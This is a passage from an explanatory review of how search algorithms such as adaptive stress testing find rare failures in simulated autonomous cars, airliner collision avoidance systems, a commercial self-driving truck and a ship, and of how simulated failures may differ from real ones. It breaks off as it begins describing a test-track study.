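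Another way to reduce the number of tests is to concentrate on where failures are most likely. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) starts at the edges of the test space, on the grounds that physical failures tend to occur at extremes such as the highest reversing speed. The full grid had only 1,152 trials, so the researchers could also run all of them for comparison. With many more dimensions, they could not have run every trial, and they could easily have missed failures in the middle of the range, like those in the left turn.

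High coverage doesn't guarantee that a search finds more failures. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) reports tests of motion-planning software for a surgical robot, with the possible inputs divided into 68,334 cells. One strategy tested every cell. Random testing used a similar number of tests, repeating some cells and missing others, but recorded slightly more failures. This was a single comparison and the difference was small, but the explanation applies to any grid. A cell counts as covered after one test at a fixed point, even if other inputs in that cell would make the robot fail.

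## What stops the search from scaling, and what helps?

A search that works for one simplified car can become impractical for a real system. A long run requires the search to choose many disturbances, and every additional road user multiplies the options at each step. Disturbing a camera image also involves far more numbers than disturbing a speed reading. A detailed simulator can take minutes per run, and developers have to repeat the whole search when they change the software.

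These demands on computing time multiply. If each simulation takes a minute, a team that runs 10,000 simulations of a single scenario for each weekly software release would need one computer running full-time for that scenario alone. More computers help when each simulation is slow, but they can't keep up with the growth in the number of possible runs.

### How fast the problem grows

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, extended the left turn to traffic with four other cars. Each car has the same seven options as before. They described each car by 15 positions, 15 speeds, two lanes and a turn signal that is on or off, which makes 900 states per car. The second and third columns of the table follow from these numbers.

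| Other cars | Combinations of disturbances per step | States of all cars together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 810,000 |
| 2 | 49 | 729 million |
| 3 | 343 | 6.6 × 10¹¹ |
| 4 | 2,401 | 5.9 × 10¹⁴ |

The number of states limits methods that store a value for each one. Optimisers don't store these values, but they still have to search the possible disturbance trajectories. With four other cars and eleven steps, there are about $1.5 \times 10^{37}$ trajectories.

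### Splitting traffic into pairs

Because most collisions involve two cars, Corso and colleagues split the scene into four small problems, each containing the car under test and one other car, and then combined the solutions.

For each pair, they calculated the probability $v(s)$ that a run now in state $s$ will end in a collision. The calculation works backwards. A collision has a probability of 1 and a run that has ended safely has a probability of 0. For any other state,

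$$v(s) = \sum_x p(x \mid s)\, v(s')$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows if disturbance $x$ occurs. States just before a collision get their values first, then the states before those. This is *dynamic programming*, and it finds rare failures efficiently because it starts from them.

The values tell the program which disturbances to choose. It picks each one with probability

$$\pi(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\, v(s')}{v(s)}$$

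Suppose that a hard acceleration has a probability of 0.001 and leads to a state from which half of all runs end in a collision. Doing nothing has a probability of 0.976 and leads to a state from which one run in 10,000 ends in a collision. The other five options make a collision impossible. Then $v(s)$, the overall probability of a collision, is about 0.0006. The hard acceleration accounts for 84% of that probability, so the program chooses it 84% of the time. Corso and colleagues prove that, if the values of $v$ are exact, this rule produces failures in the same proportions as they would really occur.

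One pass through all states of the four pairs takes about 23 million simulated steps, or 23 seconds at a million steps per second. For the full scene, it would take $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ steps, or 45,000 years at the same speed.

The pairs leave out interactions between the other cars. For example, one car may be about to cross the path of the car under test, but a collision is unlikely if the car under test is already waiting for someone else. A neural network therefore combines the four values:

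$$\tilde{v}(s) = w_0(s)\, v_{\text{base}}(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i(s)\, v_i(s^{(i)})$$

Here $s^{(i)}$ is the part of the state that describes pair $i$. The weights $w$ add up to 1 and depend on the situation, so the network can give more weight to whichever pair matters most. The network learns the term $v_{\text{base}}$ from scratch to cover situations that none of the pairs predicts well. To train the network, the program simulates all five cars, using the current estimate to choose disturbances. It then compares the estimate for each visited state with the run's outcome, reweighted as in importance sampling. Better estimates produce more collisions, which give the network more to learn from.

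The table compares the trained network with three other ways of choosing disturbances. Its last column gives the average log probability of a disturbance in the failing runs, so values closer to zero mean more likely failures.

| Method, five cars | Runs that failed | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo testing | 0.11% | −0.44 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.27% | −0.44 |
| All disturbances equally likely | 3.3% | −7.37 |
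| Decomposition | 22.2% | −0.95 |

To collect 100 collisions, an engineer would need about 91,000 random runs or 450 runs with the trained network, not counting training runs. Making all disturbances equally likely also produces more collisions, but a typical disturbance in those collisions is about 600 times less likely than one in the network's collisions. In one collision, the last car from the left signals a turn but drives straight on, and the car under test pulls out too early.

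The approximation is still far from exact. With exact values, every run would end in a collision if one were possible from its starting position, and the failures would be as likely as those from Monte Carlo testing, which finds failures in their true proportions. Over the 19 steps of the collision involving the misleading signal, a gap of 0.51 per step would make a run about 16,000 times less likely.

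Corso and colleagues also had to simplify the problem by letting only one of the four cars act at each step, which reduces the possible combinations of actions from 2,401 to 28. Two cars can still brake hard 0.18 seconds apart, so many failures that involve more than one car remain possible. But two cars can't both brake hard throughout the same second, because each can act only while the other does not. In real traffic, drivers often react at once to the same thing, such as a child running into the road, and this search would miss any failure that requires them to act simultaneously.

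The method also needs access to the simulator's state and assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and the disturbance. The car under test met that condition easily because it followed right-of-way rules and the *intelligent driver model*, which sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car ahead. A planner that remembers what it saw several seconds ago would have many more states, even with only one other car.

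### Long runs

Adding steps makes the search harder even if nothing else changes. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020), a car approaches a crosswalk, and the search controls six numbers at each step, as in the earlier crosswalk scenario. Shortening the steps from 0.1 to 0.05 seconds doubles the count the search controls in a five-second run, from 300 numbers to 600.

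Adaptive stress testing rewards likely disturbances, so until it finds its first failure, it may produce less and less eventful runs. Adding the distance between car and pedestrian to the reward avoids this, but some failures have no such measure to guide the search.

*Go-Explore*, an algorithm that had set records on an Atari game with very rare rewards, deals with the problem by remembering promising points and returning to them:

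1. Keep a pool of points reached so far, each stored with the disturbances that led to it.
2. Pick a point, favouring those with good scores and those the search has seldom visited.
3. Replay the stored disturbances to get back to that point.
4. Continue from there with random disturbances, and add any new points to the pool.

Koren and Kochenderfer identified a point only by its step number and its rounded latest disturbance, so their method doesn't need access to the simulator's state. The drawback is that two runs with quite different histories count as the same point if their latest disturbances are similar. The method also requires exact replays, as RRT does.

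They gave three methods 100 iterations each on three versions of the crosswalk.

| Version | Steps | Distance in the reward | Deep reinforcement learning | Monte Carlo tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | Yes | Found failures | Found failures | Found failures |
| Medium | 50 | No | None | Found failures | Found failures |
| Hard | 100 | No | None | None | Found failures |

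The medium and hard versions have the same pedestrian, car and duration, and differ only in the number of steps. The extra steps in the hard version were enough to make tree search fail. But Go-Explore was not the best choice in the versions with fewer steps. In the medium version, tree search found failures that were more likely than those Go-Explore found, and in the easy version, Go-Explore did worst of the three methods.

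A second stage found more likely failures in every case. It uses the *backward algorithm*, which trains a neural network on one failing run. Training starts near the end of the run, where only a few disturbances remain to be chosen, and then starts from progressively earlier points. The network can depart from the original run if it finds a more likely way to fail.

### Searching in a cheap simulator first

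The backward algorithm can also carry a failure from one simulator to another. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first searched a fast, simple simulator for a collision at a crosswalk. They then applied its disturbances in a detailed simulator, where the collision might no longer happen, and trained a network starting ten steps before the end. Each time the network produced a collision, the starting point moved back four steps. If the starting point moved back five times in a row without a collision, the program rejected the failure as a product of the simple simulator's errors. This rule could also discard a real failure that unfolds very differently in the detailed simulator.

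The table shows how many simulated steps the program took to find a failure. The network starts untrained in the third column, while in the fourth it starts with what it learned in the simulator that takes less compute.

| What the cheap simulator simplifies | Detailed simulator only | Backward algorithm, new network | Backward algorithm, reused network | Steps in the cheap simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
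| Longer time steps | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| Rounded positions and speeds | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| No tracking of the pedestrian over time | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
| No simulated laser scanner | 135,000 | 6,330 | Not possible | 100,000 |

The method needed between 4.7% and 44% as many detailed steps with a new network, and as few as 6% with a reused one where reuse was possible. Whether this saves time depends on how much faster the simple simulator is. Without tracking, the method ran 112,000 simple steps to save about 42,000 detailed ones, which saves time only if a detailed step takes at least 2.7 times as long as a simple one. For the laser scanner, the method would save time even if both simulators ran at the same speed.

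Koren and colleagues also tried the method on DriveSim, a detailed simulator made by NVIDIA. After 265,450 steps in a low-fidelity simulator, the method found a collision in DriveSim in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, running the low-fidelity steps in DriveSim would have taken nearly four weeks. They did not compare this result with a search run entirely in DriveSim, and the car under test was still controlled by the intelligent driver model.

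Reusing the network sometimes failed completely where a new one succeeded, so Koren and colleagues advise trying reuse first and starting again only if that finds nothing. A more basic limit is that the first search has nothing to pass on if a failure depends on something the simpler simulator leaves out, such as glare on a camera. Koren and colleagues warn that the method could therefore seriously underestimate a failure probability, although it is suitable for finding an instructive failure.

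Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use a cheap system to decide which expensive tests to run, without assuming that its failures are real. They first fit a model to the few expensive results available. To judge a new scenario, their program takes $n$ similar scenarios and calculates

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat{y}_i - \beta z_i\big) + \frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} z_j$$

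where $\hat{y}$ is the danger the model predicts for the expensive system, $z$ is the danger measured in the cheap one, and the second sum covers $k$ further cheap tests. The factor $\beta$ is large if the two systems tend to agree and close to zero if they don't. Suppose the predictions average 0.4, the matching cheap results average 0.5, the further cheap tests average 0.7, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.5, because the cheap tests suggest that this kind of scenario is more dangerous than the first few indicated. The program also favours scenarios unlike those it has already tested.

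Two tests evaluated a driving planner on recorded traffic from the nuPlan dataset. The test that needed less compute replayed the recording regardless of the planner's decisions, while the one that needed more compute let those decisions change what happened next. About 32% of the scenarios that the method selected were failures, compared with 21% to 23% for random selection. Only a small part of this gain came from the lower-compute test, because its results correlated weakly with those of the other test (about 0.15 where failures occurred).

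They were more useful for a vision system, where the simulated test used computer-generated copies of real street scenes and the correlation was about 0.5. The system failed on 24% of the selected scenes, compared with 14% when the program replaced the simulation results with an equal number of extra predictions from its own model. For a four-legged robot, with a limit of 30 tests, the method found slightly more failures than the best earlier method, including severe ones that the earlier method missed. That comparison rests on only two repetitions.

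Even the quicker tests can still be slow. Each one took 83 seconds for a robot arm, so Parashar and colleagues ran only 110, compared with 2,000 for the four-legged robot, whose tests took two seconds each.

### Images, laser scans and instructions

A search that could change every pixel of a camera image separately would have too many options, even for a tiny image. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) tested a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from images of 8 by 16 pixels. With only two brightness levels per pixel, there would be about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possible images at each step.

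They reduced the choice to one number, the largest change allowed to any pixel. Marabou, a tool for proving properties of neural networks, then found the change within that limit that would turn the aircraft furthest to the left or right. The search only had to choose the strength and direction of the change.

In 400 ordinary simulations, the controller ended within about a metre of the centre line each time. With changes of up to 3.5% of the brightness range, the search took it more than 10 metres off the line. The search steered the aircraft to the right and then sharply back to the left, because a constant push to the left wasn't enough. When Julian and colleagues replaced Marabou with the best of 5,000 random changes at each step, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres from the line. Further simulations showed that the aircraft left the taxiway only if it crossed the centre line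 in a gap between the painted dashes, which gives the developers something specific to fix.

Tree search took one to six hours, and deep reinforcement learning took 24 to 36. But Marabou needs the network's weights, so this part of the method isn't black-box, and the network had only 32 of the units that make proofs difficult. The probabilities are also doubtful, because Julian and colleagues based the probability of a disturbance only on its strength. They therefore treated a pattern designed to mislead the network as just as likely as a shadow that changes the pixels by the same amount.

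A physical model of the sensor gives more realistic disturbances. Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, added simulated rain to laser scans from 123 real driving scenes. The search chose only how heavily it rained and a random seed, and the rain model calculated which laser points would vanish, shift or reflect off drops. The system under test had three modules, which detected vehicles, tracked them and predicted where they would go. It failed if it lost a vehicle, misplaced one by more than 2 metres, or made a prediction more than 15 metres wrong.

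In heavy rain, adaptive stress testing found failures in 51% of scenes, compared with 25% for random testing. In lighter rain, the figures were 32% and 22%. Both methods ran for the same number of iterations, but adaptive stress testing took 90 minutes per scene and random testing took 60. At that rate, adaptive stress testing would take nearly eight days to cover all 123 scenes on the single desktop computer that Delecki and colleagues used.

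The tests used realistic perception software but no planner, so the results don't show which errors would lead to a collision. In one scene, rain made a car in the next lane appear to be turning into the test vehicle's path. A planner might have braked hard, or waited for another scan, which might have shown the car staying in its lane.

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) connects analysis of the perception network with analysis of the rest of the system, and demonstrates the method on an emergency braking system. According to the survey by Corso and colleagues, the search first replaces the perception network with two simple substitutes, one that is always right and one that performs as badly as possible. It then looks for situations in which the car is safe with the first and crashes with the second.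 If an obstacle is very far away, a brief error does no harm, and if it appears directly in front of the car, even perfect perception may not prevent a crash. Only the situations in between need a computationally intensive search for images that mislead the real network. The method requires engineers to separate the perception network from the rest of the system, which they can't do if a single network turns images into steering.

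Some newer driving systems also take instructions in ordinary language, which adds another kind of input to test. *ICR-Drive* (2026) changes only the wording of the instruction and keeps the driving environment fixed. This takes far fewer runs than varying both, since testing every combination of 50 wordings and 1,000 traffic scenarios would take 50,000 runs. However, it can miss failures that a particular wording causes only in particular traffic.

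### New versions of the same system

An update usually leaves most of a system's behaviour unchanged, so an earlier search may show where to look for failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) applied this idea in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* to systems that learn by trial and error. A well-trained simulated humanoid fell only about once in 110,000 attempts to stay standing, too rarely for a program to learn what made it fall. It had fallen much more often earlier in its training. The researchers trained a neural network on those earlier falls to predict the chance of a fall from a given starting posture. Their search draws many postures at random, tests the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the humanoid falls.

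| System | Random testing | Starting from earlier failures | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, median attempts until a fall | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |
| Simulated car, median attempts until a crash | 1,000 | Not available | 5 |

Across five trained versions of each system, the median saving over random testing was a factor of 3,100 for the humanoid and 198 for the car. Starting the humanoid from every posture that had caused a fall in training, as a conventional suite of past failures would, was far less efficient than using the predictions. The network only has to rank the postures correctly, not estimate how often the final version falls, and it can learn the ranking from a weaker version if both tend to fall from the same postures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method won't work if the final version fails in entirely different ways. Their search also chooses only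 the starting conditions, not the disturbances during a run.

*Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) reuses whole searches. For each new version of a system, a network combines the solutions from earlier versions with a new one learned from scratch, much as the five-car search combines pairs. Corso and Kochenderfer tested ten versions of a car with a blind spot that shrank from 30 to 6 degrees, and ten versions of an agent that learned to avoid an opponent on a grid. Reuse halved the training steps for some versions of the agent and cut them more than tenfold for some versions of the car.

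A simpler kind of reuse, keeping the previous search's network and retraining only its last layer, did less well. In Corso and Kochenderfer's tests, the new search started well but usually ended up worse than one trained from scratch. Combining earlier solutions could also take longer than starting afresh if the systems differed too much, as it did on grids with different walls and goals. Letting the network adjust each old solution to the new system fixed this, cutting the training steps by up to half.

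Like scene decomposition, Go-Explore and the backward algorithm, this method has been successful only with simple planners, in this case the intelligent driver model and the agent on the grid. The versions also differed in ways that made reuse easier, since a shrinking blind spot removes failures but never adds any. A real update can fix one fault and introduce another. Earlier searches are a good guide to whether the old fault is gone, but the program may have to rely on the part of the network that starts from scratch to find the new one, in which case reuse saves little.

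## Has it found failures in systems built for real use?

Most of the driving experiments so far tested simple planners, such as the intelligent driver model, that no company would use to drive a real vehicle. Commercial systems fail less often and have more safeguards, so a search that works on a simple planner might find no failures in them. The best evidence that it can comes from a collision avoidance system for airliners and, since July 2026, from a self-driving truck.

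### A collision avoidance system for airliners

Large airliners must carry a system that detects an approaching aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. TCAS has done this since 1993. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to replace it, hoping to prevent more collisions with fewer unnecessary alerts. In 2015, while ACAS X was still in development, *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, described a search for the most likely ways a prototype could fail.

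The FAA supplied the prototype as compiled software. The researchers could start it and advance it one step at a time, but they couldn't see its internal state. They built a simulator around it with models of the aircraft, sensors and pilots, and the search controlled only the simulator's random seed. After each one-second step, the simulator returned the probability of what had just happened and whether there had been a near collision, meaning the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment.

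The seeds determined how the simulated pilots flew. Without an advisory, they changed speed, height and direction according to a statistical model based on radar data from all of US airspace. They always obeyed advisories, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for each later one.

The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Random testing with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. The researchers chose starting positions likely to bring the aircraft together, and the search then looked for the worst that could follow, so the 18% and 25% are not estimates of risk. In the other encounters, either no near collision was possible or the search missed one.

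Most of the near collisions had several causes. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude before a pilot had reacted to the first advisory. In others, one aircraft turned unusually fast, or a pilot flew hard in the wrong direction during the five-second delay.

The encounters between three aircraft exposed a fault in the design. When two aircraft approach each other, their systems exchange messages so that one climbs and the other descends. With three aircraft, each pair exchanges its own messages, and these can conflict. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the others go around it. In several encounters the search found, all three aircraft received conflicting messages. Their systems gave all three the same climb rate to follow, so they kept closing in without gaining vertical separation.

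The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it. The result is good evidence that the method can find a real design fault without guidance on where to search, but weaker evidence that it finds faults the developers would otherwise miss.

Other failures depended on simplifications in the simulator. In some encounters, one aircraft suddenly climbed or descended towards another just as they were about to pass. ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic well before it tells them to manoeuvre, which makes such mistakes less likely, but the simulated pilots ignored these warnings. The simulated sensors also had no noise. Even a realistic failure may not be worth fixing, because a system that guards against sudden manoeuvres has to alert pilots more often when nothing is wrong.

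### Where the new system does worse than the old one

A replacement can be safer on average and still fail in situations that the old system handled well. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, developed a search for such cases. It runs two copies of the simulator with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and the other with TCAS. The two encounters are identical until the systems give different advice. At the end, the search receives a reward for each:

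| Outcome | ACAS X simulation | TCAS simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Near collision | $+R$ | $-R$ |
| No near collision | $-d_1$ | $+d_2$ |

Here $R$ is a fixed reward, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the smallest distances between the aircraft in the two simulations. The search also receives the log-probability of each step, as in ordinary adaptive stress testing. It therefore looks for a likely encounter in which the aircraft nearly collide when using ACAS X but not when using TCAS.

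Lee and colleagues ran this search from 2,700 starting positions, kept the ten best runs from each, and repeated the experiment with the two systems' roles reversed.

| | Only ACAS X fails | Only TCAS fails |
|---|---|---|
| Near collisions in 27,000 runs | 28 | 39 |
| Starting positions that led to them | 10 | 22 |

The second row is the fairer comparison, because runs from the same starting position can be almost identical. If the two systems were equally prone to such failures, a gap this large would appear by chance about 5% of the time.

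Random simulation gives much stronger evidence that ACAS X is safer overall. In nearly six million encounters drawn from the airspace model, the probability of a near collision was 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS and 1.7 in 10,000 with ACAS X. In a different set of encounters, ACAS X gave 52% fewer alerts.

The search showed that reducing alerts can make some encounters more dangerous. In one, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second towards another in level flight. TCAS alerted both crews early enough, but ACAS X alerted them later, and the climbing aircraft could not level off in time. The reverse search found encounters in which TCAS changed its advice. In one, two aircraft met almost head-on at the same height, and the pilots' delayed responses to successive advisories made them cross in altitude three times. ACAS X gave its advice slightly earlier and did not change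 it.

Lee and colleagues judged all 28 ACAS X failures to be rare in real operations. They reported their findings to the developers to inform the design and help assess the remaining risk. The results became part of the case for certifying ACAS X. In September 2018, RTCA, the US organisation that develops aviation standards, accepted the system as the successor to TCAS.

The same approach has also found failures in flight-planning software. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes tests, carried out with engineers from GE Aviation, of a commercial flight management system that was still in development. One part of the system predicts an aircraft's path from a list of waypoints and the conditions along the route. The researchers wanted to find problems that engineers miss when they test a system against its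 written requirements. Their search made its choices one at a time but received a score only at the end of each simulated run. It found more failures, and more likely ones, than the methods it was compared with.

### A commercial self-driving truck

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* describes the first use of AST and DiFS on a commercial driving planner. The planner belongs to Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. It generates many possible paths, chooses one using a ranked set of rules, and then adjusts that path for safety and comfort. Separate safety functions can override the planner.

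In the test, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway. The search changes only where the truck perceives that vehicle to be. The errors follow bell curves that widen with distance, with standard deviations in metres of

$$\sigma_x = 0.02x + 1, \qquad \sigma_y = 0.00625y + 0.2$$

where $x$ is the distance ahead and $y$ the distance to the side. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, a typical error is 2 metres lengthwise and a little over 20 centimetres sideways.

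The researchers treated these errors as the largest that a sensor would be allowed to make, and did not measure them on a real sensor. They argued that a truck whose sensors met this requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This argument overlooks errors that persist. The model draws a new error at every step, so a long series of errors in the same direction is extremely unlikely. But a badly aligned sensor could place every vehicle 20 centimetres too far to the left on every trip, while staying within the limits at each step.

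In random testing, the intelligent driver model collided in 40% of runs and the commercial planner in none. The researchers then trained AST and DiFS with 1,000 runs each and tested them in 300 more.

| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2,000 | 0 | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 | −2,870 |
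| DiFS | 300 | 3% (9 runs) | $0.52 | −1,491 |

The costs cover cloud computing time for the final runs. With training included, AST cost about $17 and DiFS about $20, compared with about $31 for the random runs that found nothing.

None of these percentages shows how often the truck would crash on a road. AST caused collisions in 94.6% of runs because it had learned which errors lead to them and supplied those errors. Going by the log-probabilities, a typical AST collision was around $10^{599}$ times less likely than a typical DiFS collision, if the runs that ended in collisions were about equally long for both methods. DiFS was also designed to produce failures, so only the random runs can be used to estimate frequency. There were no collisions in 2,000 random runs, which puts the rate below about 0.15% for this manoeuvre and this noise.

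AST is the better choice for an engineer who wants failure examples quickly, but DiFS gave more varied and much more plausible ones. DiFS also had very little data to learn from, because the truck simulator was too slow for the tens of thousands of runs that DiFS had in Delecki and colleagues' experiments.

AST's success depended heavily on its learning rate, which controls how much the network changes after each batch of data. In preliminary trials of 300 runs each, it caused collisions in 96% of runs with a rate of 0.0003, but in only 3% with a rate of either 0.001 or 0.00005. A team that tried one of the less effective rates first might have concluded that the planner was very hard to make fail.

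To judge whether the truck could have avoided the nine DiFS collisions, the researchers compared the braking needed to prevent each one with the truck's maximum of 7 m/s². For example, a truck closing in at 10 m/s needs to brake at 5 m/s² if it has 10 metres left, but at 10 m/s², which is beyond its limit, if it has only 5. Four of the collisions exceeded the limit, so the researchers classed them as unavoidable and attributed the other five to the planner. But the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, so earlier braking might have prevented some of the "unavoidable" collisions too. In ten further runs, the truck came within 1.5 seconds of a collision but avoided it.

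### Turning 300 collisions into three patterns

The researchers used principal component analysis to summarise 300 collisions from AST:

1. Put the collisions into a table $D$, with one row for each collision and columns for the errors at each time step.
2. Find the patterns of error over time that account for most of the differences between rows. These are the principal components. Keep the first few as the columns of a matrix $V_k$.
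3. Calculate $D^* = D V_k$, which describes each collision by a few numbers that give the amount of each pattern in it.
4. Sort the results into groups of similar cases with a standard clustering method. This produced three groups.
5. Convert each group back into a full sequence of errors with $\hat{D} = D^* V_k^T + \mu$, where $\mu$ is the average error at each step.

An engineer then has three typical sequences to study, which the researchers call "eigenfailures". When they fed these sequences back into the simulator, the truck collided in every scenario they tried. The components also showed that errors mattered most just before the collision.

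For errors in the distance ahead, however, the summary's first three components account for only 40% of the variation between collisions. Sideways errors were much more consistent. The researchers concluded that errors in distance have more influence on the outcome, but the opposite is also possible. If every collision needs the same sideways error while the distance error can take almost any value, the distance error may hardly matter. Engineers could check this by removing one kind of error and running the simulation again.

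Some of the patterns also come from the search itself. The truck collided only if the errors shifted the other vehicle to the left, yet AST first shifted it to the right. The researchers attribute this to AST's search for the highest reward. An engineer looking for a sensor fault that matches the whole sequence would be looking for a rightward shift that the collision doesn't require.

The researchers tested how well the trained search transfers by moving the cut-in point 5 metres closer or farther away. The truck collided in all 100 runs of each version, but both versions are nearly the same as the original. A different manoeuvre, or traffic with several vehicles, would be a much harder test. Torc funded the work, and three of the nine researchers are its employees. The study did not examine whether the same errors would make a real truck collide.

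### A ship with two others in its way

The evidence for ships is at an earlier stage. In November 2026, Sitorus and colleagues tested a ship's collision avoidance system in a simulator built from separate models of the engine, rudder, autopilot and other parts. The search controlled two other ships by giving each one up to five new waypoints, with a turn of at most 30 degrees at each waypoint. It could choose the next waypoint only when the ship had nearly reached the previous one. The search used waypoints because earlier methods that steered the ships directly produced erratic courses that no real ship would follow.

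The reward favoured small changes of course and courses that would intercept the ship under test. The search had access to positions, speeds and steering commands but not everything inside the models, so Sitorus and colleagues gave its neural network a memory of earlier observations. After ten million training steps, the search caused collisions in 68 of 100 traffic situations. An earlier version that controlled only one ship had found near misses but no collisions.

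The memory made little difference. Over five training runs, the network with memory caused collisions in 66.8% of situations on average, and the same learning method without memory caused them in 65.2%. A third method caused them in 51.8%. Each training run took about five to eight days on 64 processor cores. Sitorus and colleagues compared only these learning methods, so the results don't show how many collisions random waypoints would have caused. They also measured success on the same 100 situations they had used for training.

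The ship's avoidance system was a simple demonstration with a known weakness. It responded to only one other ship at a time, by cutting the throttle to half and turning a fixed angle to starboard. Finding collisions in it shows that the search works, but not that the search would find any in a commercial product.

When Sitorus and colleagues made the ship turn to port instead of starboard, the share of situations in which the trained search caused a collision fell from 68% to 19%. They then trained the search for another ten million steps on both versions of the system, and the figure rose to 55%. A developer who tested an update without retraining the search could easily have mistaken the drop for a large improvement in safety.

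### What carmakers use

Published experiments show what a method can do, but not whether companies use it. Song and colleagues presented 17 methods from the research literature to 21 practitioners at one carmaker, including system architects, engineers and testers, and recorded their reactions. The methods did not include AST or DiFS, but 16 of them, like those two, search for or generate dangerous situations.

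The company's testers already used two of the same techniques: subset simulation, which is a form of multilevel splitting, and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves through possible scenarios in small random steps. They said that the large number of variables in a traffic scenario limits both. They also valued tests at the edge of what a car can physically handle, where differences between systems show up most clearly. For example, emergency braking might just prevent a collision when no other response would. They thought it would be useful to check updates by searching for situations in which a new software version behaves worse than the old one, as the search with ACAS X and TCAS did.

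The practitioners were more doubtful about searches that look for violations without regard to realism. Two reinforcement learning methods change the traffic until the car breaks a requirement such as a speed limit. The practitioners questioned whether the resulting scenarios were plausible and found some hard to interpret. They had the same doubt about a method that alters individual pixels, because a real camera might never record such an image. But they took seriously an experiment in which a printed pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt misled the car. They had seen related problems in which cars partly or entirely missed pedestrians whose clothes blended into the background.

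Some obstacles had little to do with the algorithms. Many of the company's scenarios are recordings of real drives, which its tools can't freely search or alter, and its infrastructure can't yet run simulations with arbitrary changes at scale. If a recording only plays back what happened, a search can't make another car brake half a second earlier, for example. Several of the newer methods also chain together large models, such as one to choose the most dangerous vehicle, another to plan its path and a third to generate the camera images. The practitioners thought fitting such a chain into their existing tools would take a lot of engineering work, and they wanted a common way to compare the methods before deciding which were worth the effort.

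## Do failures found in simulation also happen in the real world?

Researchers made a commercial truck planner collide, but only in simulation, and a real truck might have behaved differently. Engineers call the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one the *reality gap*. It can come from the simulated road, sensors, vehicle physics or traffic, or from the timing of the software.

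*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors that can result. A *false alarm* occurs when the system fails in simulation but not in reality, so engineers spend time on a fault it doesn't have. *False confidence* occurs when the system passes in simulation but fails in reality. In the left-turn example, simulated brakes weaker than the real ones could cause a false alarm. A simulated camera that always sees the other car could cause false confidence if low sun sometimes blinds the real camera.

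False alarms, which are simulated failures that wouldn't happen in the real world, are easier to catch than false confidence, where the simulation misses a real failure. Engineers can repeat each simulated failure on a test track because there may be only a few dozen. The missed failures are somewhere among thousands of simulated passes, and engineers can't tell from the results which passes are wrong.

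### Why a search tends to find the simulator's faults

A search program looks for any run that violates the safety property, whether the fault lies in the system under test or in the simulator. Suppose a car would really fail in 100 of 100,000 scenarios, and the simulator reproduces all 100 failures but also shows a failure in 1% of the safe scenarios. The simulator is correct in 99% of scenarios, but 999 of the 1,099 failures it shows, or 91%, are false alarms.

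The proportion of simulated failures that are false alarms rises as the car improves. If the developers fix the faults behind 90 of the real failures, the simulator will still produce about 1,000 false alarms, which will then make up 99% of the failures it finds.

A guided search can make this worse, because it concentrates on the region where it first finds failures. If the simulated brakes are too weak, the cars may collide without any unusual disturbance. Adaptive stress testing would then rank that collision above a real failure that requires a rare event. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a search may also discard a promising scenario because the simulator wrongly shows it to be safe.

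### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested simulated failures on a full-size car. They first built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, from laser scans and photographs. The car ran Baidu's Apollo 3.5 driving software.

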